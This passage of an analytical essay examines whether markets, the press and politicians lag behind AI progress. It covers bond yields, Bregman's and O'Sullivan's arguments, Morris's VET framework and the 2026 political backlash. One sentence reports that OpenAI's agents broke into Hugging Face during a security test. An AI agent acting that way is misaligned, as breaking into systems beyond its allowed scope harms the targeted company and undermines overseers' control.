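| None | 3.0 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3.3 per cent |
| One in three | 4.3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 9.1 per cent |
| Certain | 11.7 per cent |

A one-in-three chance of the greatest boom in history adds only about 1.3 percentage points to the annual interest rate on a 30-year bond. People who had become 20 times richer would hardly notice the bond's payment, so buyers value it almost entirely for the two-in-three chance that there is no boom. They therefore pay about 30 per cent less for the bond, which raises its return by a little over one point a year. A bigger boom would barely change this, because the payment would already be worth almost nothing to them if the boom came.

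A yield of 2.5 per cent is therefore strong evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of explosive growth. It is much weaker evidence that they think the chance is below one in three, because nobody can observe *ρ*. If people were more patient and *ρ* were zero, the same one-in-three chance would give a yield of about 3.2 per cent. The actual yield in 2025 was lower than the formula gives even with no boom, so the inputs are off by at least half a percentage point, which is more than a 10 per cent chance of a boom would change the yield.

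Changes in yields are just as ambiguous. The 30-year real yield rose by about one percentage point between the start of 2023 and 2025, roughly as much as a new one-in-four chance of the boom would add. But governments also borrowed heavily in those years, and central banks had stopped buying bonds. Either can raise yields even if expectations about AI don't change.

### Other reasons to distrust the bond market

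The *g* in the formula is growth in the spending of people who buy bonds, which may differ from growth in the economy. If machines took over most work and their owners kept the gains, a nurse with a pension might expect to be poorer even in an economy growing at 30 per cent. She would then want to save more, which would push interest rates down. But people who expected to own the machines would want to borrow. If a data centre returned 30 per cent a year, its owner could outbid anyone who wanted to borrow at 3 per cent, so it is hard to see how rates could stay low once the boom had begun. They might stay low for a long time before it, though.

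Uncertainty has a similar effect. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may save more as a precaution, which could partly offset the rise in interest rates caused by expectations of growth.

Few investors can bet on a date 20 years away. A fund manager who sold long-term bonds in 2023 because of a view about 2045 might lose her clients before events proved her right, and if the AI killed everyone, she would never collect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer part of this objection well by pointing out that she would profit as soon as other investors came to share her view, long before the AI arrived. An ordinary household can make a version of the bet by borrowing for 30 years at a fixed rate, as Ines did with her mortgage, though she did it only because she needed somewhere to live.

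Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested investors' expectations more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by measuring American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made explosive growth or extinction seem more likely, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors may have lowered their estimate of future growth, or of the chance of either extreme outcome. The second explanation is quite plausible, since a model that is merely good can make extreme outcomes seem less likely to investors who had feared or hoped for more. But the study covers only a small number of releases, and other news moved bond prices in the same weeks.

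Spending on AI is weak evidence in the other direction. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Star. If the equipment loses a fifth of its value each year and investors want a 10 per cent return, it has to earn about $195 billion in its first year. That is a large sum for four companies but well under 1 per cent of American output, so an investor could support all of this spending while expecting AI to be no more than a very profitable industry.

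## The argument that public discussion lags behind AI progress

Polls and bond yields roughly show what people expect from AI, but not whether they know what it can already do. Several writers believe that most people don't know, and that journalists, politicians and academics are still arguing about AI systems that companies replaced years ago.

People can be out of date about what AI systems do now, how fast they are improving, or how much could change if they keep improving. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 is probably behind on what AI does now. A programmer who uses the newest tools every day knows what they can do, but may still be astonished by next year's. Ines, the bookkeeper who expected faster invoices, could be well informed about current systems and their rate of improvement, yet never have asked what would happen to her job and her mortgage if machines could do nearly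 all mental work.

Someone can learn what AI does by using a current model for an afternoon, and can see how fast it improves from a list of dated results. But nobody knows yet how large its effects will be. A person who doubts that AI will transform human life disagrees with a forecast, and calling that doubt a lag assumes that the forecast is right.

### The complaint from 2021 to 2026

In his 2021 blog series "The Most Important Century", Holden Karnofsky complained mainly that people don't take the stakes of AI seriously enough. He argued that AI able to automate science and technology could make this century the most important in human history. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He wanted readers who found this plausible to stop and think about it before getting on with their lives.

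Karnofsky also argued that the steady growth most people consider normal can't last. At 2 per cent a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years, and our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms. Each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth must therefore slow or stop at some point, and the last two centuries are a strange exception in human history. This is a good reason not to assume that the future will resemble the present, but it gives little reason to expect the break in this century rather than in one of the next eighty.

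Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that there was a "missing mood" (openparliament.ca). Setting aside the risk of losing control of AI, he said companies expect to come close, within a few years, to building machines that would make all mental labour economically redundant. He thinks people hear this plan without reacting as they would if they believed it might work.

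In early 2025, John Loeber wrote in *Nobody's Thinking Enough About AI* that forecasts of AGI within five years had become mainstream among people in the industry, but that there was "not a peep from policymakers". This was an overstatement, since President Biden had signed an executive order on AI in 2023, Britain had set up a taskforce on frontier models, and the European Union had passed its AI Act. Loeber conceded in a footnote that governments did discuss AI as a matter of national security and regulation. He had a better case when he complained that they had no plan for its economic and social effects.

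The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman combined all three complaints in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026). He compares the rising line of AI progress to that of carbon dioxide in Al Gore's climate film. He argues that the left, including many journalists and academics, now denies the evidence on AI as the right once denied the evidence on the climate. He begins with Noam Chomsky, who in 2023 called chatbots a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching", and with the phrase "stochastic parrots". The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors coined that phrase in 2021 for programs that string words together by probability without understanding them.

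Bregman thinks the sceptics have since retreated, first saying that AI could not reason, then that no serious business used it, then that businesses used it but AI was a bubble. This is a retreat only if the same people made each claim, and he doesn't show that they did. Someone can also consistently believe in both a bubble and a transformation. Bregman himself points out that the railway bubbles of the nineteenth century ruined investors and still left a rail network behind.

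### Checking Bregman's claims

Bregman states that AI capabilities double every three months. He bases this on METR's time horizons for programming tasks, which he gives as 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. The rise from 40 minutes to 6 hours is ninefold, or a doubling about every 3.8 months, which is close to the four months that several other estimates give. The larger problem is that he applies a trend in programming tasks to AI capabilities in general without saying so, although AI has improved much more slowly at work that no computer can check.

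Bregman's correction of a well-known MIT study is mostly convincing. According to the headlines, the study found that 95 per cent of corporate AI pilots brought no measurable return. Relying on an analysis by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bregman reports that the 95 per cent includes the 80 per cent of companies that never ran a pilot. So out of every 100 companies, 20 ran a pilot and 5 succeeded, which matches his figure of about a quarter of pilots succeeding within six months.

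He concludes that the headline got the result "backwards", which goes too far. Fifteen of the 20 companies that tried had not succeeded after six months, though some may have succeeded later. He adds that more than 90 per cent of workers at the companies in the study regularly used ChatGPT or Claude. That is good evidence that people find chatbots useful, but not that their employers earned anything from them.

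He also claims that no major news site put Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with powerful hacking abilities, on its front page the day it was announced. He writes that the Guardian gave more prominence to a Vogue cover with Anna Wintour and Meryl Streep. Readers could check the front-page claim against archived home pages, but he names no other site and doesn't say how many he looked at. Even if he is right, reporters probably had little information that day beyond Anthropic's own account of a model the public couldn't use, so coverage over the following month would be a fairer test.

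His best evidence is Anthropic's annualised revenue (a month's sales multiplied by twelve), which rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026. It is hard to believe that so many customers would pay so much for a product that didn't work, even if some overpay because it is fashionable.

### Old impressions and unreleased models

The simplest explanation for a lag is that people judge AI by old or weak models. Bregman imagines a sceptic who asked ChatGPT for a limerick in 2023, got a bad one and closed the tab. Loeber says that even regular users may not notice improvement, because it comes in small steps and the chat window looks the same. In a guest post for VentureBeat in late 2025, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg complained that casual users had judged GPT-5 by its surface flaws.

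Usage figures support this explanation. In the summer of 2025, before GPT-5 came out, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users used its "thinking" models on a given day, so hundreds of millions of people were judging AI by models well short of the best available.

But better information about today's models wouldn't be enough to correct people's sense of the pace, because people underestimate exponential growth, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. Someone who saw the time horizon rise from 4 minutes in 2023 to 40 minutes in 2024 might add another 36 minutes and expect 76 minutes in 2025. Bregman's figure for 2025 is 6 hours, close to the 6 hours and 40 minutes they would get by multiplying by ten again.

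Even programmers who used AI tools made this mistake. Early in 2025, Loeber heard colleagues say that AI coding assistants couldn't handle deep problems or understand a large body of code. They were largely right about the assistants they had, but Loeber thought they were refusing to imagine three more years of improvement. For some of them, the improvement took only about a year. By early 2026, Andrej Karpathy was using agents to help with most of his code. *Things Aren't Changing That Fast* quotes his guess that well over a tenth of engineers were having a similar experience, while only a few per cent of the general population knew about it.

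Another explanation is that AI companies have information the public can't get. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, from September 2026, contrasts a typical manager, who uses AI to search and to polish emails, with a data scientist at Anthropic who watches new models beat optimistic predictions all day. The large laboratories work with finished models weeks before release and see early results from future models months ahead, so they often warn about progress that nobody outside can see.

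This head start is small compared with the lag caused by outdated impressions of AI. If time horizons double every four months, a laboratory that is two months ahead has a model that handles tasks about 1.4 times as long. By Bregman's figures, the time horizon was 4 minutes in 2023 and 12 hours in early 2026, so a person whose idea of AI dates from 2023 is behind by a factor of 180. The head start matters more for judging whether progress is speeding up, because METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic depends heavily on three unreleased models. People who distrust a claim they can't check aren't in denial, and a company that wants them to believe it could publish more.

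### The press, the left and the expectation of continuity

Bregman blames journalists for ignoring the story. James O'Sullivan makes the opposite complaint in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, that reporters present every small improvement in a language model as a step towards AGI, often using the companies as sources. Neither writer counts articles, so it is impossible to say who is closer to the truth. They could both be right if the press gives a lot of space to predictions and little to what the models have done.

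The way newspapers choose stories probably matters. Editors look for events such as resignations, and steady growth, even a doubling every four months, doesn't produce an event on any particular day. In September 2026, an Anthropic employee who had been there four months resigned and warned that AI could end humanity. Posts about it drew 142 million views on X, although Axios notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others had been saying similar things for years.

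Bregman's political explanation has less support. He mentions that the Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using Claude and ChatGPT, which would certainly leave them less familiar with AI. Opinion on data centres has also split by party very quickly in at least one state. The Marquette Law School poll asked Wisconsin voters whether the costs of large data centres outweigh the benefits:

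| Voters who said yes | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 53 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Independents | 55 per cent | 76 per cent |
| Democrats | 56 per cent | 85 per cent |

*Figures collected by Alberto (2026), in *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*.*

The gap between the parties grew from 3 points to 30 in four months, but the question was whether data centres are worth having, not whether AI works. A voter who opposes a data centre because she expects AI to take her job believes AI is very capable. The parties hardly differed on AI in general. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a poll in which 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By the autumn, the politicians most alarmed about superintelligence included Bernie Sanders, one of the most left-wing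 American senators.

Rosenberg thinks talk of "slop" and bubbles is a defence mechanism, the first stage of grief at the prospect that people will no longer be the cleverest beings on Earth. This may be true of some people. But one could just as easily say that enthusiasts believe in superintelligence because they long for it, and neither explanation helps to decide who is right about AI.

A last possibility is that people in rich countries have got used to continuity. A fifty-year-old in 1945 had seen two world wars, the collapse of empires and the spread of cars and radio, so a prediction that everything would change again may have sounded reasonable. Today's fifty-year-olds have seen the Soviet Union's collapse, the rise of the internet and a pandemic, but their daily routines have changed less. The earlier readiness to believe predictions of change also produced the false alarms about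 automation in the 1960s. Surveys in which most people expect profound change from AI don't fit this explanation well, unless people tell pollsters one thing and plan their lives around another, as Ines did.

A good test of these explanations would be to show people a dated record of AI progress and ask what they expect before and after seeing it. Their expectations should change a lot if ignorance causes the lag, and much less if politics or grief does. Bregman, Loeber and Rosenberg cite no such experiment, so their explanations remain plausible guesses, though the one about old models is much more plausible than the others.

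### The case for discounting the talk

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the public hears too much about superintelligence. He argues that the people who warn of it most loudly are building it and benefit from the warnings. If a company is making humanity's last invention, investors may forgive it for not making a profit. If the invention could also kill everyone, the company can present itself as the only responsible guardian and treat ordinary regulation as trivial. He adds that predictions of AGI in five to twenty years suit this purpose because they are near enough to justify huge investment but too distant for anyone to be held accountable for them.

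Meanwhile, in his view, people whom AI already harms get less attention. He describes warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who watch footage of abuse to train AI to recognise it. Governments could help these people now without knowing whether superintelligence is coming.

A claim is weaker evidence when the person making it has a motive to exaggerate, though it may still be true. If a company would announce that AGI was near whether or not it was, listeners learn nothing from its announcement. People with less to gain, such as academics, outside testers and employees who resign, are better sources. Many of them also expect very capable AI, though usually later than the companies do.

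O'Sullivan's charge that the date keeps slipping is partly right. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected date came steadily closer between 2016 and 2024, rather than staying equally far off. But Loeber reported that the median date for AGI on Metaculus in early 2025 was May 2030, and presented it as steadily getting closer. By July 2026, the median was October 2032. If both figures come from the same question, as they appear to, the median forecast went from about five years away to just over six during eighteen months of very fast progress.

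Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of O'Sullivan's claim about attention by showing people news headlines about AI, some of them about catastrophic risks. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about extinction but not less worried about AI's other harms, as Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) notes in *VET*, so people can apparently worry about both. But O'Sullivan's complaint is mainly about parliaments' limited time and foundations' limited money, which the experiment didn't cover.

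Events in 2026 went against his view that talk of extinction protects the companies from regulation. The warnings made senators want to regulate, and Axios describes the laboratories as being in "full panic" that September, afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI.

Sceptics can also point out, as *Things Aren't Changing That Fast* does, that the people who talk most about AI are unusually heavy users. These people also have a reason to exaggerate, because "This changes everything" raises money and a claim of useful incremental improvement doesn't. Bregman, who had never written a line of code, is also a heavy user and has used AI to build apps, websites and a voice-controlled teleprompter. One reader commented on his essay that someone who can't program can't judge whether such code will last.

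The reader is right about durability, but Bregman's teleprompter did work, and he couldn't have got one this way in 2023. Heavy users know what AI can do but are poor judges of how far it has spread, and they are the ones who are out of date when they assume that a dentist's working life has changed as much as theirs.

Someone with no time to study the evidence can reasonably discount confident predictions, because most of them fail. But the discount shouldn't reduce the probability to zero. Someone who gives every confident forecast of upheaval a one in ten chance would give the forecast about AI the same chance, and that was enough for Karnofsky to make AI a priority in 2016.

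### Hype, doom, denial and normalcy

Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, offers a framework called VET for comparing these positions. The letters stand for valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast the technology, its adoption and its effects are moving). She uses it to describe four narratives common in the American media.

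| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | One of Morris's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow | Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" |

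Hype and doom differ only in whether they expect AI's effects to be good or bad. This helps explain why O'Sullivan can treat the industry's promises and warnings as a single sales pitch, and why one person can hold both views. Axios describes an Anthropic employee who spends her weekends discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Bregman fears engineered viruses and a handful of trillionaires, but he also hopes for a "zero-hour work week".

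Morris thinks all four narratives mislead people. Hype leads them to overlook how slowly useful technology can spread. Self-driving taxis, for example, are still rare despite a better safety record than human drivers. Doom makes people overestimate unlikely disasters and, by portraying AI as so powerful, may also make them trust it too much. Denial leads people to compare AI with perfection when they should compare it with the doctors and officials who do the work now and also have biases and make mistakes.

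She also finds it contradictory to say that AI doesn't work and that firms will adopt it too fast. But both can be true, because poor technology can spread when the buyer doesn't suffer from its faults, as with the badly designed flats in "Slopworld 2035".

Morris's criticism of normalcy only partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. She argues that AI's discoveries in mathematics, and Mythos's ability to find security flaws, show much faster progress than this narrative allows. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the models may keep improving fast, and expect the delay to come from adoption. Evidence of fast adoption would count against them, and Morris does cite layoffs at software companies and slower hiring of junior programmers, but these come from the industry where they would expect AI to spread first. She also cites their earlier work as an example of denial, so they appear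 under two of her four headings.

The VET framework is most useful for separating questions that people often treat as one. Someone who dislikes AI can ask herself whether she also thinks it doesn't work, and why. But VET has no dimension for the size of the eventual change. Two people could agree on all three dimensions even if one expects AI to matter as much as the internet and the other expects it to matter as much as farming. The framework easily accommodates Loeber's and Bregman's complaints about capability and pace, but not Karnofsky's complaint about the stakes.

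### How the debate changed during 2026

In the spring of 2026, Americans became angry about AI unusually quickly. Mint's *The American rebellion against AI is gaining steam*, from May, reports that AI had gained importance faster over the past year than any other of the 39 political issues one polling firm follows, though it still ranked below the economy, immigration and foreign policy. Membership of Facebook groups opposed to data centres had roughly quadrupled since December, to about 360,000. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed four council members who had approved a $6 billion data centre a week earlier. Someone fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed another data centre.

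The same month, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told graduates in Arizona that the change AI was bringing would be "larger, faster and more consequential than what came before", and they booed him. TAG24's *AI anxiety goes on full display with voter unease* connects such scenes to students' fear that AI will make their expensive degrees useless. The graduates apparently did not boo because they thought Schmidt's prediction was absurd.

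In September, public discussion turned to the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Officials in Washington were still uneasy about an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. On 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science, who stayed at the company, publicly agreed that AI could kill humanity.

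Lawmakers reacted within a day and a half. Axios reports that Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and that Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for a way to switch AI off in an emergency. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had long argued for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Later that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until federal safety rules existed.

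The companies themselves then asked for a slower pace. On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, an industry-wide agreement on pace, and international cooperation. Altman agreed with him. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

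Wang's essay of 22 November went further than most earlier warnings from inside the industry. He criticised his colleagues' "lazy" thinking in assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is building it safely. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that he thinks the technical problems of making AI more capable are probably solved. He expects AI to take over AI research, which he thinks is much easier than the Riemann hypothesis.

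According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang believes that only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" still keep AI from greatly surpassing people in every field. He writes as if these were minor. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that they will take decades, since know-how comes from practice in real workplaces and experiments can't be rushed. A reader could accept everything Wang says about intelligence and still expect people's lives to change slowly.

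### What people are now paying attention to

The votes of November 2026 were mostly about data centres as buildings, and voters could weigh water use against tax revenue without any opinion about whether AI will transform human life. They approved 40 of 41 measures described as limits on data centres, but Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of those that passed were in Ohio. Some were bans, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. The Kansas measure, according to Talking Points Memo, prohibited a type of battery storage. CBS News had found earlier in the year that concern about the environment and local resources drove people's doubts about data centres, though more people thought the buildings would help local tax revenue than hurt it.

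Concern about jobs comes closer to the subject. Graduates who think AI will make their degrees worthless understand part of what it would mean if machines did most mental work. But politicians have mostly treated the threat to jobs as one more economic worry. In March, the analyst Noah Daponte-Smith told GZERO Media that he expected AI to be "background music" in the elections, making people more anxious about prices and work without becoming the main issue. His prediction turned out to be about right for most voters.

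Serious attention to AI's dangers is new, but by the end of the year discussion of them in Congress had largely caught up with AI progress. Common Dreams reports that when Wang published his essay, Representative Yassamin Ansari replied that Congress could not wait until 2027 and should pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders called for the same measures and a national moratorium on data centres.

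Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, shares their alarm and agreed with most of Wang's essay, but he noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it. Fithian wants an immediate halt to the training of new frontier models and a deal with China. He also wants public discussion to "stop taking its cues from the AI industry". O'Sullivan has a similar complaint, though Fithian takes superintelligence far more seriously. The two moments in the autumn when lawmakers spoke up most urgently both followed a statement by someone who worked, or had just worked, at an AI company, which supports Fithian's complaint.

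Much less of the new attention goes to the other changes transformation would bring, such as who would own the machines, how governments would raise taxes if wages shrank, or what schools would be for. Loeber complained about this in early 2025, and it was still mostly true in November 2026. One reason may be that the most alarmed politicians want to prevent superintelligence altogether. If a ban worked, nobody would need a plan for life after superintelligence. But many of the forecasts of transformation require only cheap and competent machine labour, which a ban on superintelligence could still allow.
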